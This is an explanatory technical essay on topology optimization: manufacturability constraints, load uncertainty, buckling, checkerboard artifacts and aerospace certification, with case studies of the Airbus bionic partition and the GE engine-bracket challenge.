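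f(p) = min over r and k of volume[O ∩ T(r, k, p)]

O is the part together with its clamps. T is the tool and its holder, turned to orientation r, with point k of the cutting edge touching p. f(p) is the smallest collision between T and O across the available orientations and cutting points. If f(p) is zero, the cutter can reach p without hitting anything. Otherwise, the program raises the sensitivity at p, so the optimizer tends to leave metal there.

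Some of that metal carries little of the load. Since the total amount of material is fixed, less remains for the members that carry most of the load, and the part becomes less stiff. How much stiffness is lost depends heavily on the part and on the directions from which the cutter can approach.

| Part | Directions available to the cutter | Compliance, as a multiple of the unconstrained design's |
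|---|---|---|
| Cantilever beam | One | 8.57 |
| Cantilever beam | Two, opposite each other | 2.86 |
| GE engine bracket | One | 1.66 or 1.93, depending on the direction |
| GE engine bracket | Six, along the three axes | 1.13 |
| Quadcopter frame | Ten sampled orientations | 2.45 |
| Support bracket held in a vice | Ten sampled orientations | Less than 1.01 |

The constraint barely reduces the support bracket's performance, but it makes a beam cut from a single direction more than eight times as flexible as the unconstrained one. With six directions, the cutter could already reach every part of the unconstrained engine bracket, so the remaining 13% loss probably comes from how the program applies the penalty, not from a limit of the machine.

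A round cutter cannot make an inside corner sharper than its radius, so *A Subtractive Manufacturing Constraint for Level Set Topology Optimization* (Morris, Butscher and Iorio, 2020) constrains the shape's curvature. The user enters the cutter's radius, a rough model of the tool head and, optionally, the milling directions.

Mirzendehdel and colleagues acknowledge that their formula checks whether the cutter fits at each point but not whether a clear path leads there. They expect this to matter only in rare cases, such as a small tool inside a large cavity. The formula also omits tolerances, surface quality and cutting forces. Engineers can check these after the run, but including them in the optimization takes a lot of computation and needs more research.

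### Shapes that lock in their moulds

To cast a part, a foundry pours metal into a mould and later separates the mould from the part. An undercut, such as a recess in the side, can lock the two together. Optimizers can prevent this with a rule about density along the direction in which the mould opens. *Multi-constrained 3D topology optimization via augmented topological level-set* (2022) describes a version for SIMP. On each side of the parting plane, where the halves of the mould meet, the densities along any line towards the plane must satisfy

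x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ

Once the line enters metal, it must stay in metal until it reaches the plane. This excludes undercuts and internal cavities together.

*CAST* (2026) lists further checks for real moulds, including wall thickness and draft (a slight taper that helps the part slide out). Recent methods can also optimize the opening direction, curved parting surfaces and additional dies that pull out sideways. *CAST* builds the pull direction into the way its software represents a shape, so the restriction applies from the start. According to a survey that *CAST* cites, designing parts that can be removed from their moulds is still an open problem for diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators.

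### Meshes that nobody can easily edit

Even a shape that a machine could make may come in a form that is hard to use. The optimizer produces a collection of small elements, often with stepped surfaces. Engineers normally work with a boundary representation, a computer-aided design (CAD) model made of exact faces and edges. They need those faces to specify, for example, that a hole must be 8 millimetres wide and how far it may deviate from that width. Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed (2021) note in *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* that designs made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, often need conversion before other engineering software can use them.

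Converting an optimized shape into a CAD model is easier when an earlier model exists. If an optimizer has only adjusted the outline of an existing part, the method in *Seamless Integration of Analysis and Design* (2022) can use the original CAD model as a guide when it rebuilds the result, but a topology-optimized part has no original model to use.

In *Topologically robust CAD model generation for structural optimisation*, Yin, Xiao and Cirak (2019) solve this by thinning the solid part to a skeleton of chains one voxel wide, while preserving its connections and holes. Their program treats the chains as a frame of struts, then rebuilds the part in a CAD system from standard solid shapes. The new model has as few dimensions as possible, which makes it easier to edit.

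A model with exact surfaces can still be hard to edit. *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) explains that methods for reconstructing boundaries still leave out driving dimensions, the numbers that control the rest of a model. If a customer wants two bolt holes 5 millimetres further apart, an engineer with a well-built CAD model changes one number and the surrounding ribs follow. In a reconstructed model without driving dimensions, someone may have to redraw the ribs.

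The shape does not show which dimensions its designer would have wanted to change. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), which tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on rebuilding editable models, notes that several equally reasonable sequences of modelling steps can produce the same part. It therefore scores the accuracy of the final geometry separately from how reliably the CAD model responds to edits.

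### More than 80 designs for a satellite frame

In *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026) tested the manufacturing settings of Fusion 360, the commercial program that McClelland's guide covers, on a real design problem. The team, based mainly at the UK Astronomy Technology Centre in Edinburgh, needed a frame for a CubeSat (a small satellite of standard size) that would carry a folding telescope.

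The brief required the greatest stiffness, a mass below 1.5 kilograms, symmetry, and, to withstand vibration, a lowest natural frequency of at least 100 hertz. The team also entered limits for three processes. For printing, they set a build direction, an overhang angle of 45 degrees and a minimum thickness of 5 millimetres. For milling, they entered a cutter 10 millimetres wide and 40 millimetres long up to the shoulder, with a 60-millimetre head. For casting, they set an ejection direction, a draft angle of at least 3 degrees and the same minimum thickness. They assigned a different aluminium alloy to each process.

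The software returned more than 80 designs in under two hours, and all of them met the frequency target. But the printed design that the team examined more closely broke the overhang limit entered in the software. Chahid and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement of the preserves and obstacles, which left the algorithm too little room to comply.

The team used that printed design to demonstrate the remaining steps. They exported it as an editable CAD model, reanalysed it and put it back into the satellite assembly. At this stage, designers typically add holes and simple regular surfaces, which make a part easier to draw and its tolerances easier to specify. Chahid and colleagues still judged the shapes far from ready for manufacture. Milled and cast versions would need features for holding the part during machining or measurement, and printed versions would need more work on orientation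 and supports.

They concluded that set-up can take so long, "at least for now", that the benefits appear mostly in critical, high-value parts. They found the software most useful early in a project, for brainstorming, choosing a process and making rough cost estimates. They did not report how many hours set-up took, so their conclusion about set-up is a judgement from one project rather than a measured comparison with conventional design.

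### Don't current tools already include manufacturing limits?

Some users of optimization software get much further than the Edinburgh team. Claus Pedersen of the software company Dassault Systèmes told the National Academies workshop about a 2019 contest to optimize a race-car suspension part for printing, milling and casting. His team finished in less than a day, using software that applied manufacturing constraints, rebuilt the results as CAD models, checked them against the design requirements and simulated the printing process. The entry won first prize, so engineers are no longer right to reject every optimized part as impossible to make.

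But the settings cover only what somebody has already turned into a formula. Each new constraint removes one reason to reject a design, but often exposes a narrower problem. For example, once researchers had opened sealed cavities, they had to specify how wide the openings should be. An engineer can still reject a part that meets every setting if nobody can clamp it in the machine.

At the same workshop, Sigmund said that people can optimize only what they can quantify. William King replied that working out how to quantify things is a key gap. Clamping may be the next thing to be quantified. Chahid and colleagues plan to investigate whether they can enter the features needed for manufacture and measurement as preserved regions before the software runs.

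## Why can a design meet its stated loads and still fail?

A bracket can carry every load in its brief in simulation, be made exactly as drawn, and still sag or collapse in use. Several mistakes can cause this, each needing a different fix, and the broken part alone may not show which one occurred. The engineer may have left out a load, the optimizer may have maximized stiffness when the danger was buckling, or the simulation may have given a weak shape a good score.

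### A load missing from the brief

Yang and Wang illustrate the cost of a wrong load with two springs that share one unit of material. One spring gets an amount x and the other gets 1 − x. As in SIMP with p = 3, the stiffness of each spring is the cube of its material. The forces on the springs are θ² and (1 − θ)², where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the load divides. A spring's compliance is the square of its force divided by its stiffness, so the total is

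C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives θ/x = (1 − θ)/(1 − x), so the best choice is x = θ. The compliance is then θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ, so a designer who compared only the minimum compliances would conclude that θ hardly matters.

A designer who assumes θ = 0.5 divides the material equally, giving each spring a stiffness of 0.125. If θ is really 0.2, the forces are 0.04 and 0.64. The second spring then carries nearly all the load with half the material, and the total compliance is 3.29, which is 229% more than the best design for that load. More specialized designs can do far worse. A designer who assumes θ = 0.2 puts 80% of the material in the second spring. If θ is really 0.8, most of the force falls on the first spring, and the compliance is 51.2.

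A design can be excellent for a load in one direction and nearly useless for a load in another, as a single bar shows. If a steel bar 100 millimetres long and 5 millimetres square is fixed to a wall at one end and pulled straight out at the other, a straight bar is the best shape because all its metal lies between the force and the support. The optimizer would remove any metal off to the side, just as it removed the unused corner of Sigmund's bracket.

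The bar resists a sideways push on its free end far less than a lengthwise pull. Moving that end 1 millimetre along the bar's axis stretches the bar by 1 millimetre, but moving it 1 millimetre sideways lengthens the bar by only 0.005 millimetres. If a hinge holds the bar to the wall, the bar therefore barely resists a small sideways movement. If the wall clamps it rigidly, the bar resists by bending, but it is still about 1,600 times less stiff sideways than lengthwise. Two bars spread into a V would resist movement in both directions, but the V is less stiff for its weight under a straight pull, so the optimizer would not choose it if that were the only load specified.

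Yang and Wang found an extreme case of this in a cantilever that filled 40% of its design space. They optimized it for a load halfway up the free edge, then moved the load down to 35% of the height. Its compliance was then more than 2,000 times that of the best design for the new position. They warn that such figures are not physical percentages. The moved load pushes on empty space, which the program gives only a tiny artificial stiffness. A real part would have no material there to carry the load.

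They then reserved a strip of solid material, two elements deep, along the loaded edge. With the strip, the same shift caused a loss of only 4%, and a shift to 20% of the height caused a loss of 14%. The strip is a small precaution, but an engineer would add it only if they suspected that the load might move.

### Designing for several loads at once

The general fix is to optimize one design for several loads at once. Sigmund's student program adds up the compliance under each load, which gives large loads more weight because compliance grows with the square of the force. At equal stiffness, a load one-twentieth the size adds only 1/400 as much to the total. This may explain why the software that McClelland describes can leave a lightly loaded mounting point disconnected.

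Another option is to minimize the largest compliance, but then a load that bends every possible design can dominate the result. Yang and Wang avoid this by comparing each compliance with the best one they could find for that load:

minimize z, subject to C_t(x)/V_t ≤ z for every load t

Here C_t(x) is the compliance of design x under load t, V_t is the lowest compliance found for that load, and z is the worst ratio. The same formula can include uncertain supports. In one problem with five possible load positions, a compromise design's compliance was within 5% of the best for each position.

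Such a compromise is not always available. In 32 of the 98 test cases to which Yang and Wang could apply the approach, the compromise design still exceeded the 5% limit for at least one possible load or support. Better optimization might improve some of these designs enough, since the program finds only local optima. But sometimes no compromise can meet the limit. In the two-spring example, the best compromise between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 is to divide the material equally, and the loss is still 229% at each value. A designer can avoid that loss only by finding out which load the design will actually face, and Yang and Wang also developed a method for choosing which questions to ask.

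Robust optimization also covers only the loads that someone has listed. Yang and Wang found that a design could pass at every listed load position but fail badly just outside that range. Someone has to think of an unusual load, such as the astronaut's kick in McClelland's guide, before it can be included.

### The right load, but the wrong kind of failure

A part can also fail under a load that the engineer entered correctly. Press down on an upright plastic ruler and it hardly shortens, until it suddenly bows sideways. This is buckling. For a straight column with hinged ends, the critical load is

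N_E = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length. The ordinary compliance calculation contains nothing comparable. It assumes that twice the load causes twice the movement, however large the load becomes.

Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, measured the effect of this omission on a column three times as tall as it was wide. The optimizer chose from a grid of 1,504 small bars and used a quarter of the available material. When stiffness was the only goal, it placed the material in slender uprights near the centre, with few connections between them. Compliance fell by about 80% from the uniform starting design, but the predicted buckling load fell by 84%. In a second version, where the bars could also resist bending, the buckling load fell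 by 95%.

They saw the same thing in a frame shaped like an upside-down L, with a load pressing down on the corner. The load sits directly above the upright, so the horizontal arm adds little stiffness, and the optimizer removed most of it. But the arm had been stopping the top of the upright from moving sideways. Compliance fell by half, but the buckling load fell from about 26 times the applied load to less than 5.

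The obvious fix is to require a minimum buckling load. This made the column only slightly less stiff. The results below are for the version with hinged bars, with buckling loads given as multiples of the applied load.

| Limits added to the stiffness goal | Compliance | Predicted buckling load | Highest load reached, as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 1.1 | 108% |
| Buckling load at least equal to the starting design's | 32.1 | 6.9 | 90% |
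| Buckling load at least twice the starting design's | 33.4 | 13.9 | 88% |
| Limits on behaviour after buckling as well | 37.9 | 25.6 | 108% |

The last column comes from a more detailed simulation of the finished designs, in which Ferrari and Sigmund added a sideways push equal to a thousandth of the main load. Both designs with only a buckling limit failed 10–12% below their predicted loads. In the one with the higher limit, the bars at the foot gave way and the column suddenly lost its strength. The designs with bending-resistant bars fell only 1–2% short. A buckling limit is worth having, since the lower of the two made the hinged column about six times as strong for a 2% loss of stiffness, but an engineer cannot assume that the column will carry its full predicted load.

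### Why the best column is sensitive to small flaws

Optimization tends to produce parts that can buckle in several ways at nearly the same load. A thin-walled square tube shows why. Under compression, the whole tube can bow, or its walls can ripple while the tube stays straight. If the amount of steel is fixed, a wider tube must have thinner walls. The load at which the tube bows rises with the square of the width, but the load at which its walls ripple falls with the fourth power of the width. Making the tube 10% wider raises the bowing load by 21% and lowers the rippling load by 32%.

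By this calculation, the tube fails at the lower of the two loads, so it is strongest at the width where they are equal. At any other width, it has spare strength against one kind of buckling, which an optimizer trades for strength against the other.

The calculation, however, assumes a perfect tube and treats the two kinds of buckling as independent. A real tube is slightly crooked, so it begins to bend as soon as it carries a load. *Interaction of local and general buckling*, a slide on stiffened plates and thin-walled columns, describes how this bending puts extra compression on one side, which ripples early and loses stiffness. The whole column then bends further, which compresses that side even more. The effect is greatest when the two buckling loads are close together.

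Van der Neut (1969), in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members*, analysed a simplified box column in which only two opposite walls carry the load. Dubina and Ungureanu (2014) set out his results in *Erosion of Interactive Buckling Load of Thin-Walled Steel Bar Members*. Once a wall ripples, it keeps only about 41% of its stiffness. Therefore, if the load at which the whole column would bow is between 1 and about 1.7 times the load at which its walls ripple, even a perfect column collapses explosively when the walls ripple. Initial waviness of a fifth of the wall thickness (0.4 mm in a 2 mm wall) reduced the column's calculated strength by 30%.

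Even very small flaws can matter. Hutchinson and Koiter, in *Postbuckling Theory*, give an approximate rule for structures that are weaker when they buckle towards one side than towards the other:

1 − P_s/P_c ≈ √(cδ)

Here P_c is the buckling load of the perfect structure, P_s is the buckling load of the real one, δ is the size of the flaw, and c is a constant that depends on the structure. If cδ is 0.01, the structure loses 10% of its strength. A flaw a hundred times smaller still reduces its strength by 1%. Hutchinson and Koiter hoped that research on thin-walled columns would end what they called the "naive approach" of designing for equal local and overall buckling stresses.

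Physical tests support the concern. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with an optimization program that used the standard linear buckling calculation. All five showed significant interaction between different kinds of buckling, and the researchers highlighted a "violently unstable and unpredictable form of failure" in which the whole panel and its stiffeners buckled together.

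Dubina and Ungureanu point out that a column's real strength is highest when its two buckling loads are close, even though that is also where it falls furthest below the calculated strength. Engineers therefore don't necessarily need to keep the two loads far apart. The optimized column may be the strongest for its weight and still be weaker than its designer thinks. According to Dubina and Ungureanu, the safety margins in ordinary design codes can cover losses of up to 30%, but larger losses need detailed analysis with realistic flaws. A 30% loss requires a safety factor of at least 1.43. McClelland's factor of 2 to 3 would be enough if the engineer applied it to buckling as well as stress, though the collapse would be just as sudden.

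Jean Carlson and John Doyle developed a broader theory of designed systems in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review that covers the theory, calls such systems "robust-yet-fragile" because they perform well under the disturbances they were designed for but can be surprisingly sensitive to small, unexpected ones. The description fits an optimized column that carries a heavy load but loses much of its strength to a slight waviness, and it fits at least as well a design that fails under a load left out of its specification. But the theory also covers organisms and how failure sizes are distributed across complex systems, so it is more useful as a comparison than as a way to calculate what a column can carry.

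### Putting flaws into the calculation

Ferrari and Sigmund's solution was to control what happens just after buckling starts. They describe the load a perfect structure can carry as

λ = λ₁(1 + αξ + βξ²)

where λ₁ is the buckling load and ξ is how far the structure has moved into its buckled shape. If α isn't zero, the structure can carry less when it buckles towards one side, so a small push in that direction can bring it down early. If α is zero and β is negative, the load it can carry falls whichever way it moves. The researchers therefore required α to be almost zero and β to be positive. The resulting column, in the last row of the table, had thick bars spread across its width and many diagonal braces. It carried more than its predicted buckling load, at the price of a compliance about 20% higher than that of the stiffness-only design. With bending-resistant bars, the price was 37%.

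An engineer can also describe the flaw directly. *Difficulties in truss topology optimization* suggests treating the bars as curved from the start and requiring them to meet the stress and stability limits. This resembles Sigmund's method of optimizing the eroded and dilated versions of a part alongside the nominal one. This approach protects against the flaws the engineer describes, but a different flaw may still cause an early failure.

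Buckling limits are also harder to compute than a stiffness goal, because moving material changes the stresses throughout the part, and those stresses affect when it buckles. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) criticizes published methods that leave this effect out of the sensitivities. This omission produced inferior designs, and the optimization broke down when the required buckling load was high. Researchers are still refining the calculations. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) proposes a test for whether two kinds of buckling coincide at the optimum or only appear to.

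Even a perfect buckling limit covers only buckling. The part may still crack after many load cycles or deform slowly when hot.

### Shapes that are stiff only in the simulation

Even when the brief contains the right loads and goal, the simulation can overestimate how well a shape will perform. The best-known case is the checkerboard, a region where solid and empty elements alternate, so the solid ones meet only at their corners. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, a guide to a commercial optimizer, warns that such a result is "not a valid design".

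The calculated stiffness of a checkerboard is artificially high. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) explains that Díaz and Sigmund showed this in 1995 by comparing it with the calculated stiffness of the same amount of material spread evenly. Their result disproved the earlier idea that checkerboards might represent some efficient fine structure.

Most programs use simple square elements, which make a checkerboard of solid and empty squares appear stiffer than it would be in real material. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node, so the program passes force between them through a point with no width, where real metal could not carry a useful load. The program also keeps each element's edges straight between its nodes, which prevents the squares from deforming as real material would. The SIMP penalty on intermediate densities doesn't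 apply to a checkerboard, because every element in it is either solid or empty.

An engineer who draws an ordinary bracket and analyses it with the same elements would rarely notice the error, because the drawing contains no corner contacts. An optimizer changes hundreds of densities to improve the score, so it tends to find shapes whose performance the simulation overestimates.

A checkerboard comes from a wrong model, not from a missing goal. The engineer wanted a stiff part and asked for one. *HoneyTop90* (2022), which presents a short optimization program, shows this with a test beam, using the same goal, load and material limit on two kinds of elements. The beam developed checkerboards on square elements without a filter. It had none on hexagonal elements, because neighbouring hexagons always share an edge.

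Engineers can detect a checkerboard by analysing the finished shape again with better elements, because its apparent stiffness will drop. The same check would not reveal a missing load, since the new analysis would use the same incomplete list of loads.

### Filters and what they hide

Smoothing the picture of a checkerboard removes the visible pattern but leaves the underlying error in place. Sigmund and Petersson warned in 1998 that many commercial programs did this automatically.

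Elements with eight or nine nodes instead of four are a real improvement but take much longer to compute. They also don't always prevent checkerboards with SIMP. In one example, they did so only if the exponent p was below 2.29, and the usual value is 3.

Most programs instead use a filter like the one in Sigmund's bracket program, which keeps the optimizer from treating adjacent squares so differently. Sigmund and Petersson found filtering very effective but were uneasy that it rested on a rule of thumb. They wrote that such methods can produce "pictures that people want to see" without anyone knowing which mathematical problem has been solved. Bourdin (2001) later gave a full mathematical justification for a filter in a simple two-dimensional stiffness problem, and *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) shows that, with suitable methods of this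 kind, checkerboards cannot persist as the mesh becomes finer.

A filter can also hide a requirement that is missing from the brief. Sigmund and Petersson optimized the same beam with 600 elements and again with 5,400, and the finer mesh gave a much more detailed design. Under the stated goal, the added detail is a real improvement rather than another numerical fault, because more holes generally make a part stiffer for the same amount of material. The simulation is right, but the brief lacks a minimum width for the members. A suitable filter can remove both the checkerboards and the excess detail, so an engineer who leaves it on may never learn which problem the design had.

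New methods can bring checkerboards back in a less visible form. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) uses a method that sets the full elastic behaviour of every element, not just its density. Because there is no single density to plot, a checkerboard may not show up in the picture.

Other simulations can overstate a design's performance in ways that no density filter corrects. Ferrari and Sigmund added the missing failure mode, buckling, as a limit on their hinged columns, and the designs met that limit according to the standard calculation. But the calculation assumed a perfect column, and the optimizer produced designs for which this assumption overstated the strength by more than a tenth.

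## What do inspection, maintenance and certification require that the brief omits?

Even when an optimized bracket carries its loads safely, the people who machine, inspect, maintain and certify it need material and empty space that don't make it stiffer. A machinist clamps it, an inspector searches it for cracks, and mechanics clean it, unbolt it and sometimes drop it. On an aircraft, somebody also has to approve it based on written evidence.

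### Clamping the part and searching it for cracks

Printed metal parts usually need machining wherever they fit against something else. To cut accurately, a machinist needs a firm place to grip the part and a reference surface to measure from. A clamping pad may carry no load in service, so the optimizer removes it, as it did the unused corner of Sigmund's bracket. Curved struts make poor substitutes because they have no flat faces and may flex in the clamp.

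Airbus avoided this difficulty on some titanium parts for its A350 airliner by giving them exactly the same shape as the forgings they replace. According to Airbus (2026), a supplier 3D-printed the parts, Testia Bremen inspected them with ultrasound, and workers in Airbus factories then machined and installed them. Airbus presents designing shapes specially for 3D printing as a further step.

An inspector can find surface cracks with a fluorescent dye that seeps into them and glows under ultraviolet light. But the inspector has to coat, wipe and look at the surface, which is difficult inside a tangle of struts. Ultrasound can find flaws below the surface, though echoes from rough or curved metal are harder to interpret.

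The *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025), a non-binding background paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for particular attention to "mathematically optimised structures" that rely on internal features nobody can see or inspect. Workers cannot machine or treat a surface they cannot reach, so the metal there may have different properties from the rest of the part, whereas a standard optimizer assumes the same material everywhere.

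A missed crack is also more dangerous in a thin strut. Engineers who design for damage tolerance assume that a part already contains a crack slightly too small to find, and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. Suppose inspectors can reliably find cracks longer than 2 millimetres. A crack of that length cuts through a tenth of a 20-millimetre flange but half of a 4-millimetre strut. The engineer may have to thicken the strut or show that its neighbours can carry the load if it breaks. A brief that specifies only stiffness at a given weight doesn't require the engineer to do either.

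Laboratories can get some of the evidence by breaking test pieces printed alongside the part. ECSS (2020), the body that writes standards for European space projects, includes tensile specimens, full-height blanks and a powder-capture sample in its draft standard for printed hardware. But EASA wants proof that simple specimens represent the real part. For complex shapes, it expects engineers will probably have to test more than small samples, depending on how critical the part is.

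### Cleaning, knocks and repairs

A branching part can have pockets that collect water and dirt. Adding a drain hole may slightly reduce stiffness and does not improve the score. Mechanics also need more room around a bolt than McClelland's obstacles reserve, because they have to swing a wrench, often after other equipment has filled the space around the part.

Accidental damage can add loads that nobody listed. EASA's *Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) describes a threat assessment, a study of where and how badly a part might be damaged. The assessment covers fatigue, environmental effects and material flaws, as well as impacts and accidents during manufacture, operation or maintenance. Examples would include a dropped tool or a boot on a strut, which may push in a direction that the design loads did not cover. The memorandum also refers to separate guidance on a "wear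 and tear" factor of 1.33 for cabin structures that are often removed.

Repair becomes harder when one part replaces several. In the General Motors seat-belt bracket, merging eight components removed joints that could loosen, but a mechanic can no longer replace one damaged component and keep the other seven. There is also no settled guidance for repairing a damaged area by building new metal onto it. EASA limits its current policy to new parts and to printed replacements of little or no safety importance, and says the policy will need a further revision to cover such repairs.

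Merging components can also remove a backup. If two separate pieces share a load, one may hold when the other cracks. Printing the two pieces separately does not fully preserve that protection, since the same process error could weaken both. EASA thinks regulators are unlikely at first to accept the most critical parts if all their redundant load paths depend on printing.

Optimization can also make maintenance easier. *The Future of ALM* (Sander, 2016), a presentation by Airbus's head of emerging technologies, describes topology-optimized, printed safety collars that improved maintenance handling, but it gives no measurements. If the collars were easier to handle because they were lighter, the usual goal of reducing weight happened to meet the mechanics' needs as well.

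### What an approval rests on

How much evidence an authority wants depends on what would happen if the part failed. EASA's draft tables sort parts into classes from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have no effect on safety. Parts in classes A and B need full evidence of strength and material quality, those in C need a simplified version, and those in D need little beyond proof that they belong in that class.

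For the higher classes, a typical strength value from a handbook is not enough. One common standard is a value that at least 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. If test results follow a normal distribution, engineers can calculate it as

design strength = mean − k × standard deviation

The factor k becomes smaller as the number of tests grows. Suppose a printed alloy has a mean strength of 1,000 megapascals and a standard deviation of 30. With ten specimens, k is about 3.98, which gives a design strength of 881 megapascals. With a hundred, k is about 2.68, which gives 919. A strut in tension made of the same metal therefore needs about 4% more cross-section under the lower value. If an optimizer has already sized the strut for the higher value, the strut has no spare material to make up the difference.

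Printed metal can also be stronger in one direction than in another. EASA asks engineers to establish a strength value for each direction or to use the lowest value throughout. An optimized part may have struts at many angles and thicknesses, and both can affect strength, so a single number in the brief may not describe the part's strength.

Cutting weight can also change how a part fails. Vibration may stress a heavy bracket so little that its designers need to consider only the largest load. After an optimizer trims the bracket, the same vibration causes higher stresses, and the bracket may fail by fatigue, the growth of cracks under many small loads. EASA warns of this change and of lower safety margins in weight-optimized designs. AIA's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), a US aerospace industry guide, adds methods for collecting durability and damage tolerance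 data, especially for critical parts.

Approval can also depend on maintenance plans. Ashforth explains in *Regulations for AM* that US rules require both a manufacturing plan and a service management plan for engine parts with a fixed service life. An engineer who finalizes a part's shape before asking how people will inspect it may therefore have to change the shape.

Showing that printed parts comply with the rules on crash loads is particularly difficult. As of September 2025, according to EASA, there was still no established strategy for doing so. EASA explained that the accepted level of safety for conventional seats rests on engineering judgement, service experience and a limited set of tests. A printed wall that holds a crew seat has no comparable history.

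### The Airbus partition

In 2015 Airbus and Autodesk unveiled such a wall, the "bionic partition", which separates the seats from the galley in an A320. Autodesk reported that it was 45% lighter than the existing design and saved 30 kilograms, which implies that the old wall weighed about 67 kilograms.

The designers had a fuller brief than most. Autodesk's *Reimagining the future of air travel* lists a cutout for moving wide items through the cabin, a maximum thickness of one inch, and only four attachments to the airframe. The partition also had to hold two fold-down seats for flight attendants. Nagy, Zhao and Benjamin (2018), in *Nature-Based Hybrid Computational Geometry System for Optimizing Component Structure*, explain why these requirements are difficult to meet. The seat unit hangs entirely from the partition, which must survive a crash test at 16 times the force of gravity. If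 each attendant weighs 77 kilograms, the two people alone exert a force on the partition equal to the weight of about 2.5 tonnes. A removable panel, which lets a crew carry a stretcher round the corner, leaves a large hole where struts could otherwise carry that force to the fuselage.

The team used a genetic algorithm instead of SIMP. The designs connected 48 points (four supports, 16 seat attachments and 28 points around the edge) with straight struts. A growth rule based on slime mould determined which points were connected. The algorithm ran for 100 generations of 200 designs and rejected any design that, in a static simulation, moved more than 2 millimetres or exceeded half of the material's permitted stress.

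The optimization had two goals, low weight and few large holes. Nagy and colleagues added the second because passengers or objects might bump into the wall. They turned this everyday requirement into a number, but the number is only a proxy. It measures how evenly the material is spread, not whether a strut would survive a blow from a suitcase. The designers also liked that slime mould networks can route around a broken link, but the score did not include a simulation with a strut missing.

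They chose the design with the fewest large holes among those that met their target of halving the weight, then replaced each strut with a finer lattice. The finished wall consisted of more than 100 printed pieces because the printers were too small for larger ones. Nagy and colleagues report a final weight saving of 50%, slightly more than Autodesk's figure.

Sander's presentation in May 2016 said that the Airbus wall could fly on a test aircraft around the end of that year, and Autodesk thought it could appear in commercial A320s by 2018. Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Printed Parts for a Lighter Flight* (Thilmany, 2018) reported that the wall had passed recertification and that airlines were cleared to install it, although it was not in production. About a year later, Eureka's *Airbus has moved from generatively designing components to the factories* quoted Bastian Schaefer,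 who led the project at Airbus, as saying that the wall had passed its tests and taken the first steps towards certification but was not flying yet. Schaefer's statement is more reliable because it is a direct quotation, and the earlier article may have mistaken a successful test for full approval.

By then Airbus was building a second version. The first wall used Scalmalloy, an aluminium alloy that an Airbus subsidiary had created for 3D printing. For the second, the team would print a plastic mould and cast the wall in an alloy already qualified for flight. Autodesk attributed the change to "a range of variables in the manufacturing market and materials requirements". Schaefer said the new method made it possible to manufacture several units at a considerably lower cost.

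The objection was to the manufacturing method and its material more than to the shape. Autodesk's explanation is vague, and the company had a commercial interest in presenting the design as a success. Still, a stiffness calculation would not reveal the need for a qualified alloy or an affordable process. Autodesk's *The Airbus Generative Design Journey* (2020) reported that Airbus could now make the part by casting, but not that the part had entered service.

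The wall that entered service under the same name has a different structure. In *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s*, Gavine (2021) reported in April that a partition the Swiss company Bucher had developed with Airbus was going into new A320s and was also available as a retrofit. It is a sandwich panel with a honeycomb core and carbon fibre. Bucher's engineers varied the direction of the fibres, sometimes only locally, and kept the wall the same thickness throughout. The panel met the 16 g requirement, and Bucher says it weighs more than 30% less than conventional products.

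| | Printed prototype | Cast version | Bucher panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Structure | Lattice of more than 100 printed pieces | Lattice cast from a printed plastic mould | Flat panel with a honeycomb core |
| Material | Scalmalloy | Alloy already qualified for flight | Carbon fibre composite |
| Weight saving | 45–50% | About the same as the prototype | More than 30% |
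| Last reported status | Tested but not flying in late 2019 | Prototype under construction in late 2019 | In airline service |

If both savings were measured against the same 67-kilogram wall, the prototype would save 30 kilograms and Bucher's panel at least 20. The companies do not give a common baseline, so the difference may be larger or smaller.

Bucher also had to meet a requirement that is not in the prototype's published brief. Its wall carries holders for fire extinguishers, smoke masks, oxygen and life jackets, and the engineers had to allow for different holder positions within set zones. The optimizer had shaped the lattice around 16 fixed seat attachments. Holders can be attached almost anywhere on a panel, and extra fibres can strengthen a whole zone. This may have favoured a panel, though neither company gives it as a reason.

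Bucher's project overlapped with the work on the lattice. Bucher spent more than two years on development, so it must have started by early 2019, months before Airbus and Autodesk presented the cast version. Inflight credits the carbon fibre system to Bucher's in-house specialists, and none of these accounts describes Airbus choosing between the two walls. They therefore don't show that Airbus rejected the lattice and then asked Bucher for something more practical.

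### The GE engine-bracket contest

GE's 2013 contest had a much narrower brief. GE and the online engineering community GrabCAD asked the public to redesign a titanium bracket that crews use to lift and move jet engines. GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* specified the available space, the bolt holes, a minimum wall thickness of 0.05 inch and four static loads. Three were pulls of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, and the fourth was a twist of 5,000 pound-inches. The lightest designs that withstood these loads would win.

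Some participants soon asked what safety factor to use, and one wondered whether a stress just below the stated yield strength would be acceptable. Another thought the stated strength was too high. The published requirements include no safety factor and no limit on how far the bracket may bend. They give a service temperature of 75°F, about room temperature, although the bracket stays on the engine in flight. GE (2013) noted when announcing the finalists that such brackets "must withstand significant vibrations during flight", but none of the four specified loads represents vibration.

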